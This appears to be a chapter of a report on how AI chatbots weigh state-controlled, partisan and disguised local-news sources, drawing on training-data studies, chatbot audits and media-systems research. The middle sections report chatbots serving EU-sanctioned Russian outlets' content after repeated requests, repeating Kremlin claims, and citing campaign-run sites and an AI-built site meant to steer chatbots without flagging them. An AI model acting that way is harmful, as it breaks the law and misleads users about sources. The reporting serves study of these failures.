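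In these classes, "state" can also mean a region or a city. Eight of Spain's 15 regional broadcasters are now state-controlled, up from one in 2022, and Dragomir and Jasin attribute much of this to regional governments run by the conservative People's Party, which was in opposition nationally. A chatbot that introduced Valencia's broadcaster as "Spanish state media" would wrongly suggest that it spoke for the Socialist prime minister. The label would be misleading in the same way for the imaginary *Harbour Daily*, with its opposition mayor.

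### What a blanket filter would remove

An AI company that wanted to keep state media out of its answers could write that rule in at least three ways. The project's 2026 figures for Sub-Saharan Africa show how much the result would depend on the wording.

| Rule | Outlets removed | Outlets kept |
|---|---|---|
| Remove state-controlled outlets | 122 | 15 captured public, 6 captured private, 2 independent |
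| Remove every outlet that is not independent | 143 | 2 independent, both Ivorian |
| Remove every outlet that the state owns or manages | 139 | 6 captured private |

The third rule is the easiest to apply because ownership is documented, but it gives the worst result. It removes the only two outlets on the list whose editors work without interference, and it keeps six that follow the ruling party or the state, including Uhuru Media Group, which Tanzania's ruling party owns outright.

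The second rule would remove the South African public broadcaster, SABC, which runs four television channels and 18 radio stations. The project classes SABC as captured because many editors are close to politicians in the African National Congress, but also notes that the broadcaster won praise for balanced coverage of the 2024 election. South Africa has a strong private press, so a chatbot could still answer most questions about the country from local sources. In Eritrea, where the government closed the private newspapers in 2001, the same rule would leave only exiled and foreign outlets.

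In the Middle East and North Africa, 83 of the 85 listed outlets are not independent. A strict filter would remove all 83, including Qatar's Al Jazeera and Saudi Arabia's MBC, which State Media Monitor describes as commercially sophisticated, popular and still bound by their governments' red lines. The two it would keep are both Israeli, the public broadcaster Kan and the army-run radio station Galatz. Dragomir and Jasin make a reasonable case for calling them independent, since both outlets kept their editorial line on Gaza under pressure from the Netanyahu government. But a system that used this filter to answer questions about the war in Gaza would draw on Israeli public media and no Arab state-linked outlet, which would tilt its answers even if the list classified every outlet correctly.

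### Twitter's labels in 2023

Social media companies had to decide whether to remove or label state outlets before AI companies faced the same choice. In 2018 YouTube began putting notices under videos from publishers with government or public funding. In June 2020 Facebook introduced a "state-controlled media" label for outlets under a government's editorial control, and Twitter added "state-affiliated media" two months later. Twitter defined such media as outlets whose content a state controlled, and it named the BBC and NPR, the American public radio network, as examples of state-financed organisations that the label did not cover.

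In April 2023, about five months after Elon Musk bought the company, Twitter labelled NPR "US state-affiliated media" and removed it from its list of exceptions to that label. This put NPR in the same category as RT and the Chinese agency Xinhua. NPR replied that less than 1% of its annual budget came directly from the federal government, and soon stopped posting. Within days Twitter changed the wording to "government-funded media" and also applied it to the BBC. The BBC objected that the public funds it through the licence fee, and Twitter changed the BBC's label to "publicly funded media". Later that month the company removed all such labels, including those on Russian and Chinese outlets.

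The label "state-affiliated" implied state control, which was false for both NPR and the BBC. "Government-funded" was true of only a sliver of NPR's income, far below the Matrix's threshold of one half, and of part of the BBC World Service's funding. "Publicly funded" was accurate for the BBC but gave readers almost no information about its independence. When Twitter dropped the labels, it also removed them from outlets they had described correctly. NewsGuard counted 70% more likes and reposts for a group of Russian, Chinese and Iranian state accounts in the 90 days after the removal. Twitter was changing how it recommended posts in the same period, so the missing labels may explain only part of the rise.

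### How state media enter training data

A chatbot can take in state media during training or when it searches the web to answer a question. A label or filter on search results affects only what it finds by searching.

*State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) provides the best evidence on training. It includes six studies, five of them on China.

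They began with two collections of what they call state-coordinated media. One contains 530,694 newspaper articles they had traced to government scripts, which both party and commercial papers print. The other contains 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches the thought of Xi Jinping. In the first study, they searched for this text in the Chinese part of CulturaX, a public dataset of web pages used to train LLMs. They counted a page as a match if it shared so many five-word sequences with an article that one had probably copied the other, or both had copied a third text. About 3.1 million pages matched, or 1.64% of the total, about 41 times the number of pages from Chinese Wikipedia. Among pages that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the share that matched ranged from about 3% to 24%. Among pages about football or the weather, it was close to the overall average.

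Only 12% of the matching pages came from a known government or news site. The rest were on other sites that had copied the text. A developer who removed *People's Daily* and Xinhua from the training data would therefore leave most of the state's text in place.

**Memorised phrases.** Companies don't publish their training data, so the second study tested commercial models indirectly. Waight and colleagues took 1,000 20-word phrases typical of state-coordinated media, gave the models the first ten words of each and checked whether they completed the rest almost exactly. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic did so for between 3% and nearly 10% of the phrases, at least as often as for common phrases from the rest of the Chinese web. A model is very unlikely to guess ten particular words by chance, so it has probably seen them in training.

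The third study is the only one that changed a model's training data and measured the effect. The researchers took Llama 2, a Meta model that had been trained on very little Chinese, and trained copies of it further on scripted news, on other Chinese state-controlled news about similar topics, or on ordinary Chinese web pages. They then asked each copy political questions and used another model to judge which answers were more favourable to the Chinese government. The copy trained on 6,400 scripted articles gave the more favourable answer almost 80% of the time when asked in Chinese. Training on the other two sets of texts also made answers more favourable, but to a lesser extent. When asked whether China is an autocracy, the original model answered yes, while the copy trained on 64,000 scripted articles described China as a democratic country.

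In the fourth study, nine research assistants compared GPT-3.5's answers to the same questions in Chinese and in English, without knowing which was which. They judged the Chinese answer more favourable to China 75.3% of the time, but only 52.8% for questions about other subjects. A similar test with a model as the judge gave 88.2% for Claude Opus and 84% for GPT-4o, and the gap was larger in each company's bigger model. The fifth study repeated the comparison with questions people had typed into ChatGPT and Chinese question-and-answer sites, and found the same pattern.

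In their sixth study, Waight and colleagues tested whether the pattern extends beyond China. They chose 37 countries where at least 70% of the speakers of the national language live, so that one government's media dominate the material in that language. They put 4,941 questions about each country's leaders, institutions and political system to four models, in English and in the national language. The lower a country's press freedom, the more favourable the national-language answers were to the regime, compared with the English answers. In the countries with the freest press, the answers were similar in both languages or slightly more critical in the national language.

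The researchers state that this last result is a correlation. Countries with little press freedom differ from free ones in many other ways. Their languages often have little text online, and people there may write more kindly about their rulers out of fear, patriotism or courtesy. Waight and colleagues ruled out the explanation that the models are simply more positive in these languages, because the pattern disappeared when they asked about the United States and China. The comparison of Chinese and English answers has a similar limit, since Chinese web pages might be friendlier to China even if officials had scripted none of them.

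Only the added-training experiment shows cause and effect, and it used a small model trained on the scripted articles last, when they have the most influence. Nobody outside the companies knows how closely this matches commercial training. Together, the six studies still make a strong case that state media affect LLMs, but they do not show how large the effect is in current chatbots. The main tests used models from 2023 to 2025, although Waight and colleagues replicated three of the studies with newer models and posted the results on a companion website.

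These results matter for source classification because a chatbot's training affects how it weighs sources. If it has learned a government's phrasing as ordinary Chinese or Turkmen, it may be less likely to recognize the same phrasing as propaganda in a page it retrieves. This is plausible, but none of the six studies tested it.

### Sanctioned Russian outlets on request

The European Union banned RT and Sputnik in 2022, shortly after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, and has since added others. In June and August 2026 Reporters Without Borders asked six chatbots for news from the banned outlets. The Insider's *ChatGPT, Claude, and Grok bypass EU restrictions on Russian state propaganda* (2026) reports the results:

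- ChatGPT, Claude and Grok complied. They gave full summaries with headlines, links and word-for-word excerpts, and did not always mention the sanctions.
- Google's Gemini and Vibe, from the French company Mistral, resisted at first and gave in after repeated requests.
- Meta AI refused.

Meta's chatbot cited the sanctions as its reason for refusing, according to Blick's *ChatGPT et d'autres IA ignorent les sanctions contre Moscou* (2026), and Reporters Without Borders took this as proof that a chatbot can comply. Euronews' *AI serves up content from Russia's sanctioned state outlets, RSF finds* (2026) reports that a chatbot produced some of the summaries after finding pages that said the outlets were under sanctions. OpenAI promised to examine the findings more closely. Reporters Without Borders wants the European Commission to investigate OpenAI and to open infringement proceedings over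 the other chatbots.

The legal argument for applying the sanctions to ChatGPT looks strong. In May 2024, the Commission clarified that the sanctions also forbid search engines to make the banned outlets' content available to people in the EU, according to the fact-checking site Science Feedback. The Commission already classes ChatGPT as a search engine under the Digital Services Act. That is a different law, so it does not settle the question, but it would be odd to treat ChatGPT as a search engine under one law and not the other.

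The test is much weaker evidence about ordinary news answers, because the testers asked for RT and Sputnik by name. A chatbot that summarises RT for someone who wants to know what RT is saying has broken a European rule, but it has not misled anyone about the source. It is more worrying when a reader asks about the war and receives RT's account without knowing it. The Insider has also covered a study of that problem by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research group that tracks extremism and disinformation. When the questions concerned the Ukrainian draft or how people see NATO, 28.5% of the answers cited Russian sources, against 10% or less for questions about war crimes or Ukrainian refugees. In three languages, ChatGPT presented an RT article alongside verified media, citing an Azerbaijani website's reprint that a block on RT's own address would not have stopped.

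### Chatbots compared with search engines

Chatbots and search engines both return propaganda. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*, published in August 2026, compares the two. NewsGuard supplied 15 false stories that Russia, China, Iran or their allies had spread since December 2025. For each story, the researchers wrote one neutral question and one that assumed the story was true, such as why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery that Russia had in fact shelled. They put the 30 questions to six chatbots and four search engines.

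A chatbot's answer counted as a success only if it corrected the false claim at the start, analysed it accurately somewhere in the text and reached the right conclusion. On average, chatbots succeeded about three-quarters of the time. They also left the false claim unchallenged less often than search engines did, even though the test was lenient to search engines. A page of search results passed if it had one relevant link that did not repeat the falsehood, whether or not a reader would have clicked on it.

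The AI summaries above search results did worse than either. Google's corrected the false story most of the time, while Microsoft Bing's failed most of the time. Google objected that the questions were rare and that some of the answers NPR marked as failures gave useful context. The first objection is fair because half of the questions contained a false assumption, so the failure rates do not show how often an ordinary user encounters propaganda. The rates can still be used to compare products, because all of them received the same questions.

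NPR also checked the cited sites against State Media Monitor's list and several databases of Russian-linked sites. AI answers cited state-controlled and state-aligned sites about as often as search engines linked to them, but the chatbots handled those sites differently. When asked how many people had signed a petition against Taiwan's president, ChatGPT warned that the numbers seemed to come from Chinese state media and affiliated accounts, which a list of links can't do. However, state-aligned sources appeared more often in Claude's failed answers than in its successful ones, so using them may still have made its answers worse.

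All the questions were in English, the language with the most independent reporting and the one in which Waight and colleagues found the least influence from state media. NewsGuard had also already investigated all 15 stories. False claims that attract fact-checkers usually attract other reporters, so the chatbots could often find reporting on them.

### Claims that only state media report

Global Disinformation Index's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) examines subjects that pro-Kremlin sites make claims about and hardly anyone else covers. For example, if those sites falsely claim that a village has fallen, reporters rarely write that it has not. The researchers asked Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large about such subjects. Each model gave 128 answers on contested or false claims. Claude repeated the claim in 70% of its answers and Mistral in 71%.

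Claude and Mistral repeated claims at similar rates but presented them very differently. Claude flagged or contradicted 60% of the claims it repeated, and Mistral did so for 20%. Mistral presented the claim as true in 48% of cases and Claude in 28%. Asked whether Russia had taken the Ukrainian village of Volnoye, Mistral answered yes and cited only the Russian defence ministry. Claude reported the ministry's claim, named the state outlets that carried it, and added that it had found no confirmation from Ukrainian officials or independent monitors. When asked eight times, Mistral gave four different kinds of answer, from a denial to a plain yes.

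Claude had accessed TASS, the Russian state news agency, along with RT and Sputnik. The researchers never saw Mistral access any of these main state outlets, yet Mistral more often repeated their claims as fact. With only two models this could be a coincidence, but it fits the evidence that text from state media spreads far beyond state sites.

The Index also tested its preferred remedy by giving Claude a list of 191 sites to exclude. The list cut the number of answers that drew on those sites from 30 of 34 to one. The number of answers that agreed with the Russian claim was 10 in one condition and 13 in the other, too close to show any effect in such a small sample.

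### Exclusion or a label

The case for excluding state media is strongest where the law requires it, as in the EU, and where a site pretends to be something else. In NPR's tests, Meta AI attributed a story about Ukrainian soldiers overstaying in France to a report by the French magazine *Le Point*. No such report existed, but pro-Russian sites had circulated a video imitating the magazine. Nobody needs such a site to learn the Russian government's position, so an AI system loses nothing by excluding it.

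An open state outlet, by contrast, is often the first-hand source for what a government has decided or wants people to believe. The EU has sanctioned *Rossiyskaya Gazeta*, the newspaper in which the Russian state officially publishes its laws, so a chatbot in Paris that complies with the ban must describe a new Russian law from someone else's summary. A system that excluded Xinhua would have to take the outcome of a Chinese party congress from foreign reporters who had themselves read Xinhua, and its readers would get the same official account second-hand.

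Excluding an outlet can also hide where a claim began. If the filter drops Sputnik but keeps a small site that copied it, the claim reaches the system with no sign of its origin, so nothing triggers a warning. Waight and colleagues use the word "launder" for this effect in training data, and the term applies equally to search.

Labelling avoids these losses, but only if readers see the label early enough for it to change their minds. In the *Le Point* answer, Meta AI mentioned only in the sixth paragraph that it could find no official confirmation. Morgan Wack, a researcher at the University of Zurich, told NPR that such a late caveat is less of a safeguard than companies may think. Labelling also repeats the propaganda, and some readers will remember the claim and forget the warning.

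A single label for a whole outlet is too blunt, because governments care far more about some subjects than others. In CulturaX, state-scripted text was concentrated in pages about leaders and party meetings and was no more common than average in pages about football. An AI system could therefore cite the Malawi News Agency for a cabinet appointment without much comment, but treat the agency's account of a protest against that cabinet as the government's version until an independent source supported it. If none had, the answer should say so in the same sentence as the claim.

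The label should name the government and the kind of control. "Japan's public broadcaster, funded by viewers" is a more informative label for NHK than "state media". "Valencia's regional broadcaster, controlled by the regional government" would prevent the confusion with Madrid. When the evidence of control is thinner, as with Azam Media, a cautious system would write that researchers consider the outlet close to the ruling party, and name the researchers so that the outlet can dispute the claim.

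## Partisan outlets and unreliable outlets

Like governments, political parties, unions and campaign groups try to shape the news, and many privately owned papers openly favor one party. Readers and rating schemes such as Media Bias/Fact Check often call all partisan outlets "biased" and trust them less.

### From party papers to political camps

Colin Seymour-Ure, a British political scientist, coined the term "press-party parallelism" in 1974 for how closely a country's newspapers match its political parties. *Press-Party Parallelism in Turkey and in the UK* (Bayram, 2011) lists the three ties Seymour-Ure looked for: the party owns or runs the paper, the paper supports the party's goals in what it prints, and the paper's readers vote for the party.

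Thomsen (1968) wrote in *The Danish Political Press* that most Danish papers had carried a party label for more than a century, and that parties often owned or supported them. In 1960, only 8 of the country's 88 papers were independent. By 2002, 14 of the remaining 32 were.

As party ownership of news outlets died out, Hallin and Mancini broadened the idea of political parallelism to include outlets' links to general political tendencies as well as to parties. They also look at whether journalists hold political office, whether journalists' politics affect their careers, whether journalists want to influence opinion, and how freely they mix commentary with reporting.

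The broader notion also covers broadcasters. In the 1980s Italy's parties divided up the three channels of the public broadcaster RAI. The Christian Democrats had the first, the smaller secular parties the second and the Communists the third. The label "Italian public television" would have been accurate for all three, but it would have left out each bulletin's political affiliation, which a foreign viewer most needed to know.

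Hallin and Mancini also distinguish two ways a country's media can represent different views. Under internal pluralism, each outlet tries to be balanced, while under external pluralism, each camp has its own outlets and the balance exists only across all of them. An AI system may get both sides of a strike from one article in the first kind of country, but in the second it has to read several papers.

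According to Hardy's *Assessing Western Media Systems*, political parallelism has declined in Northern Europe but persists in Southern Europe. It has grown in the United States, with partisan talk shows on radio and television.

### How researchers measure it

Ownership records are easy to check, but few parties still own newspapers, so some researchers measure partisanship by surveying journalists. Patterson and Donsbach asked journalists in five countries to place newspapers and parties on the same left-right scale. American journalists placed their papers between the two parties, while British, German, Italian and Swedish journalists placed theirs closer to particular parties.

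Other studies survey readers. Van Kempen measured, on a scale from 0 to 100, how well people's use of particular papers and programmes predicts their feelings about each party. Sweden's score fell from about 14 in 1982 to about 6 in 2002. Germany had the lowest score of the EU countries she compared, although Hallin and Mancini rate parallelism there as high. She explained this by pointing to the tabloid *Bild*, whose content is clearly right-wing but whose readers' politics are much like everyone else's. Bayram concludes that ownership, content and readership are separate components, and that researchers shouldn't infer one from another. To rate the leaning of outlets cited by AI search, Yang used a score based on who shares their links, which could place a paper like *Bild* near the centre whatever it printed.

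Content analysis takes the most work. Researchers can record a newspaper's endorsements, the space and tone it gives each party, the issues it stresses, and the words it shares with party documents. Bayram counted words in national dailies before Turkey's 2007 election and Britain's elections of 2001, 2005 and 2010. One of his tests used party names, since Turkey's governing party calls itself AK Parti ("ak" means white or clean) while its critics usually write AKP. For Britain he compared how often papers wrote "Conservative" and "Tory".

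He found more political parallelism in Turkey than in Britain. In both countries, news articles were as slanted as opinion pieces, and sometimes more so. An LLM could run such tests cheaply in many languages, but they would be a poor measure of accuracy because a true report can contain slanted words.

### Four kinds of outlet that people call biased

Regular readers of an openly partisan daily know which side it prefers. The *Daily Mirror*, a British tabloid, has backed Labour at every general election since 1945. In November 2021 it reported that staff at the prime minister's office had held parties during Covid restrictions. The story badly damaged Boris Johnson's Conservative government, and the police later fined him.

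A party's political interests can affect which stories its newspaper pursues. In 2022 the Sunday edition of *Shimbun Akahata*, published by the Japanese Communist Party, reported that factions of the governing Liberal Democratic Party had left income from fundraising events out of their accounts. By early 2024 prosecutors had charged members of parliament and party accountants. An opposition party's paper has a strong incentive to look for such a scandal, while papers owned by a ruling party, like those of Tanzania's Uhuru Media Group, have a strong incentive to avoid looking for one.

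An outlet that distorts facts for its side may look much like the *Mirror* until someone checks its stories. *The rise and rise of partisan local newsrooms* (2022), a guide from the *Columbia Journalism Review* and Columbia University's Tow Center, describes Star News, a network of eleven sites, such as the *Tennessee Star*, founded by three activists connected to the right-wing Tea Party movement. The sites have an editor in Tennessee and real links to the places they cover, but they have also spread false rumours of ballot stuffing.

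**Some partisan sites hide their backers** and present themselves as neutral. The *Alaska Navigator* calls itself "independent news covering the Last Frontier". Legum (2026), in *Dark money group backing Senate Republicans launches network of fake news sites*, found that it is owned and run by One Nation, a group that supports Republican candidates for the US Senate and does not have to disclose its donors. The site discloses its ownership only in small, faint type at the bottom of the page. Its owners registered the web address in March 2026, but it carries an article dated January, which makes it look older. Legum found five more One Nation sites in other states with important Senate races.

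An outlet can fit more than one of these categories. Journalism professors have also criticised the Star sites for appearing nonpartisan. The *Navigator* credits Senator Dan Sullivan with leading the effort behind a fentanyl law that he neither sponsored nor originally co-sponsored.

Studies of chatbots sometimes combine similar faults into one figure. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports on a test of four chatbots by Forum AI, a company that evaluates AI systems. The test found that answers about elections "failed on accuracy, bias, or source selection 90% of the time", and that nearly 36% contained a factual error. More than half of the election answers must therefore have failed without a factual error. The 90% figure doesn't show whether those answers had slanted wording, cited a party's paper or relied on a fake local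 site.

### Does taking a side make an outlet unreliable?

The argument that it does has four steps:

1. A partisan outlet wants its side to win.
2. It can help its side by misleading readers.
3. It will therefore mislead them more often than an outlet without a side.
4. So an AI system should trust it less.

The first step is true of *Akahata* and broadly true of the *Mirror*, though some owners choose a political line mainly because it sells papers.

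A paper can mislead in different ways, by leaving facts out, stressing the convenient ones or inventing some. There is good evidence for selective emphasis. Brandenburg, whom Bayram cites, studied British papers before the 2005 election. Their coverage of every party was mostly negative, but they were less negative about the party they endorsed and gave more space to the issues it wanted to discuss. None of this required a false statement. Inventing facts is riskier, because rival papers and libel lawyers look for mistakes.

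The third step compares partisan outlets with neutral ones, which have their own motives. Neutral outlets may want to please advertisers or keep their access to officials. Hallin and Mancini add that political values enter the news through journalists' routines and the kind of people newsrooms hire, even when those journalists sincerely aim to be objective.

Whether partisanship is evidence of unreliability depends on the country. In a hypothetical country with 100 outlets, 50 are reliable. If 10 of the reliable outlets and 40 of the unreliable ones are partisan, a partisan outlet has a 20% chance of being reliable, compared with 50% for outlets overall, so partisanship is a useful warning. If all 100 outlets are partisan, a partisan outlet's chance of being reliable is still 50%, so partisanship doesn't help distinguish reliable outlets from unreliable ones.

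Established dailies in the United States mostly claim to be neutral, while serious papers in Greece and Italy tend to be partisan. A system that learned from American examples to rate partisan outlets as unreliable would give low ratings to the serious papers in Athens. It would then favor outlets with no visible side, such as foreign news agencies, celebrity sites and any state broadcaster with a calm tone. In surveys, journalists in the United Arab Emirates value detachment highly and scrutiny of the powerful very little, which suggests that such a system could favor outlets that rarely scrutinize the powerful.

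Knowing an outlet's side can make its reports more useful. If *Die Welt*, on the German right, and the *Frankfurter Rundschau*, on the left, report the same figure for a budget deficit, the figure is probably right. A report that hurts a paper's own side also deserves extra weight. When *The Daily Telegraph*, a Conservative paper, exposed British MPs' expenses in 2009, its stories about Conservative MPs were hard to dismiss as propaganda.

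### Reasons for caution

Bayram's finding about news pages is the strongest evidence for caution. If a partisan paper's reports are as slanted as its editorials, a system can't remove the slant by dropping the editorials. His material is from 2001 to 2010, but nothing suggests that papers have become more restrained since.

Readers of AI answers also don't see the competing papers. A Dane who subscribed to the Social Democratic paper in 1910 could buy the other three parties' papers in the same town. If a chatbot summarises a single partisan report, the answer will omit any facts the report left out, and the reader can't tell that they are missing.

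External pluralism also fails if one camp owns most of the outlets. In Hungary, where the government reportedly controlled hundreds of outlets, a system that gave every paper equal weight would mostly have repeated the government's side. Using one source from each camp is safer, but someone must first decide what the camps are.

Money from candidates is a further risk. A Republican candidate paid a consulting firm owned by one of Star News's founders and later received favourable coverage in the *Tennessee Star*, according to CJR. The network said the payments had nothing to do with the site. On the Democratic side, *Politico* found that a Courier Newsroom report about a congressman was essentially a rewrite of his press release. Courier, which employs about twenty journalists, now discloses its funders and the values that guide its reporting.

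Joshua Benton, who co-founded the Nieman Journalism Lab, took a more favourable view of partisan newsrooms in 2011. He thought they were a poor replacement for a good local newspaper but a welcome addition to one, because a left-leaning and a right-leaning site in the same state would each find stories that nobody else would. His view is a sensible guide for AI search, where a partisan report can add facts to an answer, but an answer about a contested subject shouldn't depend on one camp alone.

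### Where left and right do not fit

Many schemes record an outlet's politics as a position between left and right. Even in Western Europe, this can leave out the issues that most define an outlet's politics. *De Volkskrant*, a Dutch daily, is better known for its views on education and multiculturalism than for its position on taxes.

In Scotland, *The National* and the *Daily Record* are both left of centre. *The National* supports Scottish independence. Two days before the 2014 referendum, the *Record* published a promise of new powers from the three main British party leaders, meant to persuade Scots to reject independence. In Belfast, the *News Letter* is aimed at unionists, who are mostly Protestant, and *The Irish News* at nationalists, who are mostly Catholic. An AI system that picked one left-wing and one right-wing paper for balance could easily pick two from the same community.

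Malaysia's parties have divided largely by ethnicity. The main Malay party long controlled *Utusan Malaysia*, while a Chinese party is the largest shareholder in the English-language *Star*. The two parties governed together for decades, so both papers supported the government, but they often disagreed about relations between Malays and Chinese.

Voltmer argued in Hallin and Mancini's 2012 volume that much of the world's politics follows religious, ethnic or regional identities. She distinguished between countries with two hostile camps, like Northern Ireland, countries with many groups of similar strength, like federal Yugoslavia, and countries where one party dominates, like South Africa under the African National Congress (ANC). In the last group, the most useful fact about a paper is often its attitude to the dominant party. The ANC's opponents have included both free-market liberals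 and a party that wants to nationalise the mines, so a paper that criticises the ANC could belong at either end of the left-right scale.

Some outlets intervene in politics without following any party, as Afonso de Albuquerque found in Brazil. Hallin and Mancini accepted his point and in 2012 proposed separating the presence of rival camps in the media from the media's readiness to intervene in politics. The encyclopedia article *Political Parallelism* goes further and argues that the concept assumes that parties organise political life, which was true of Western Europe from the 1950s until recently but not of every place and time. It also suggests that the concept owes some of its popularity to the dominance of Western scholars.

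Left and right are still convenient labels for comparing newspapers within Germany or Sweden. For AI search, though, an operator would do better to describe an outlet's position in words, using local terms such as "supports Scottish independence". Bayram similarly used local terms, but with numbers, to place Turkish newspapers between the governing AKP and the opposition CHP, the two main parties in 2007, without having to decide which party was further left.

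### Chatbots and sites posing as local news

Americans call sites like the *Alaska Navigator* "pink slime", after a cheap meat by-product. NewsGuard's *Sad Milestone* (2024) defines them as sites that present themselves as neutral local news but have ties to partisan groups or hostile governments. NewsGuard counted 1,265 of them in June 2024, more than the number of daily local newspapers in the United States.

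In September 2026 NewsGuard tested how chatbots use partisan sites that pose as local news. Its analysts published the original report, *'Pink Slime' Is Infecting AI Chatbots Ahead of the Midterms*, in *Politico*'s magazine on 25 September. They asked seven chatbots election questions involving six left-leaning and six right-leaning sites and collected 168 answers. Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026) reports that 48.2% of the answers cited at least one partisan site posing as local news, and that only one answer told the reader that a site was partisan.

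If each chatbot answered the same number of questions, that makes 24 answers each, and the percentages convert exactly into whole answers.

| Chatbot | Answers citing a partisan site | Share |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 17 of 24 | 70.8% |
| Copilot | 13 of 24 | 54.2% |
| Perplexity | 13 of 24 | 54.2% |
| Claude | 12 of 24 | 50% |
| Gemini | 10 of 24 | 41.7% |
| Meta AI | 9 of 24 | 37.5% |
| Grok | 7 of 24 | 29.2% |
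| All | 81 of 168 | 48.2% |

Copilot and Claude differ by one answer, so the order in the middle of the table means little. The gap between ChatGPT and Grok is harder to attribute to chance.

Left-leaning sites appeared in 61 answers (36.3%) and right-leaning ones in 20 (11.9%). These add up to exactly 81, so apparently no answer cited sites from both sides. NewsGuard noted that the progressive networks had published much more often in that period. That could explain much of the difference without any political preference in the chatbots, since search engines would have had more of those networks' pages to find.

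In 13 of the answers (7.7%), a partisan site was the only source named in the text. These cases are the most worrying because a reader who didn't look at the links would have mistaken a campaign group's site for the local paper.

NewsGuard chose questions that involved these sites, so chatbots probably cite them less often in ordinary election answers. The company also has a commercial interest in the subject, since it sells a $4.95-a-month browser extension that shows its ratings inside ChatGPT and Gemini. Nobody has repeated the test independently. The audit counted citations rather than false statements, and some of the cited articles may have been accurate. None of these limits explains why 80 of the 81 answers did not mention the sites' politics.

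Other tests suggest the problem isn't confined to large networks. One man runs the Ballot Brief, an AI-built site meant to influence what chatbots tell voters. *Chatbot election answers are dominated by one right-wing dude* (Werdmuller, 2026) reports that *The Washington Post* found ChatGPT cited the site in 22% of its election answers and Copilot in 75%. Claude at first used voter guides from established non-profit groups, but by the second round of tests it often linked to the Ballot Brief as well.

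Foreign governments also disguise sites as local news outlets. In 2024 NewsGuard found that leading chatbots repeated false stories from a Russian-linked network of 167 such sites in a third of their answers, according to Axios' *AI chatbots spread Russian propaganda*.

### Side or concealment

How an AI system treats a source should depend much more on whether the source hides its side than on which side it takes. If the side is known, the system can name it in the answer, add a report from the other camp, and give more weight to facts that rivals agree on. None of this works if the system mistakes a campaign group for a local newsroom. It might even count the same claim on several of One Nation's six sites as independent confirmation.

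Honest outlets sometimes withhold information too. The weekly that would lose NewsGuard points for protecting its staff deceives no one about what it is if it says that it withholds names for safety. One Nation faces no such danger, and it describes its sites as independent. An operator should therefore look for false claims of independence and shouldn't penalise every missing name.

An openly partisan outlet can still lie, so whether it hides its partisanship is not the only thing that matters. The Star sites' ballot rumours would be just as false if the sites were labelled "Republican news".

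Some outlets' owners are also hard to identify. Legum identified One Nation's network from disclosures in its Facebook advertisements. The Tow Center linked a group of supposedly Catholic news sites to Metric Media, a network of about 1,200 conservative sites, through shared Google Analytics accounts and server addresses. An AI company could automate such checks and have its system read the small type at the bottom of a page, which hurried voters tend to skip.

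A chatbot can also hide a political allegiance that an outlet shows openly, for instance by writing only "according to the *Daily Mirror*" for a reader in Chicago. Adding "a Labour-supporting tabloid" would prevent that. Likewise, an answer that used the *Alaska Navigator*'s fentanyl story should attribute the praise of Senator Sullivan to One Nation, which supports his party, and add that 84 senators voted for the bill.

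## Press clubs and admission by committee

Agreement between rival newspapers is good evidence only if their reporters found the facts separately. Japan's left-leaning *Asahi Shimbun* and right-leaning *Sankei Shimbun* both station reporters in the same ministry press clubs, known as kisha clubs, where they hear the same officials and sometimes compare notes before writing. In South Korea, a committee recruited by the search company Naver decides which outlets appear on the country's leading web portal.

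An AI company could get a quick list of genuine Japanese or Korean news outlets by copying the press clubs' membership lists or Naver's list of partners. Most of the outlets listed would be real newsrooms, but some that have broken important stories would be missing.

### How the kisha clubs began

Japan's first parliament, the Imperial Diet, shut reporters out in 1890, according to the German broadcaster DW. The reporters formed an association to lobby for entry, and others did the same at government ministries.

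Japan's cabinet of 1908–11 gave the press clubs furnished and staffed offices at public expense, because officials had learned that winning reporters over worked better than censoring them (Buchmeier, 2024, *Media politics in Japan*). Before and during the Second World War, the government allowed one club per ministry, pushed out small and trade papers, and used the clubs to spread propaganda.

The clubs survived the American occupation. Buchmeier writes that the newspaper association, Nihon Shinbun Kyokai, warded off reform by presenting them as social gatherings, and that it still presents them that way. In its *Kisha Club Guidelines* (2002, revised 2006), however, the association attributes the earlier wording about friendship to the occupiers and defines a club as a voluntary institution for gathering and reporting news. Buchmeier is therefore out of date on the present definition.

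Nobody knows exactly how many clubs exist. Estimates run from 600 to 1,000, at ministries, police headquarters, local governments and large companies.

### What members get and give up

Under the guidelines, a club may admit reporters from the association's member companies and from other media organisations "in similar standing". Foreign reporters also need a press certificate from the Foreign Ministry. Each club judges its own applicants. In practice, most members work for the public broadcaster NHK, the two national news agencies, or the five groups that each combine a national daily with a television network. Magazines, freelancers, online outlets and foreign correspondents have mostly not been members.

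Members get a desk in the building, entry to press conferences and invitations to informal briefings. They often stay for two or three years and see more of officials and rival reporters than of their own colleagues. In return they accept limits on their reporting:

- Under a "blackboard agreement", members settle when they will release a piece of information, and nobody pursues it alone before then.
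- A "press agreement" extends such a promise to the whole industry, for example during a kidnapping or on news about the imperial family.
- After an informal briefing, members compare notes so that everyone has the same account.

A newspaper that annoys its hosts can lose its place, according to the European Journalism Observatory's *The enduring press freedom challenge* (2022).

The American political scientist Laurie Anne Freeman called the clubs information cartels. Like firms in an ordinary cartel, club members keep newcomers out, but instead of fixing prices they agree on when a story will appear and how far anyone will pursue it. Freeman also called the arrangement a "conspiracy against the public", borrowing Adam Smith's phrase about merchants.

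One case fits her account closely. In August 2010 the Justice Ministry allowed a rare visit to its execution chamber. David McNeill, then chair of the body that represents foreign reporters in Japan, describes the visit in *False Dawn* (2016). Officials told the ministry's club the date in advance and asked members to keep it secret, while freelancers and foreign reporters failed to get in. NHK and a few others then showed pictures without the noose.

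Buchmeier told the European Journalism Observatory in 2022 that press clubs hold the media hostage. In his 2024 article, he argues that newspapers are not captives, because they benefit from the system and have fought to keep it. The newspapers' resistance to reform supports his later view.

The big newspapers in the clubs still challenge the government on some subjects. From 2017 the *Asahi* and others kept reporting on the Moritomo scandal, in which the state had sold land for 14% of its estimated value to a school operator with ties to the prime minister's wife. The best-known description of the papers as interchangeable dates from 1989 and fits their daily reports of briefings better than their investigations.

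### The opening of 2009–10 and its reversal

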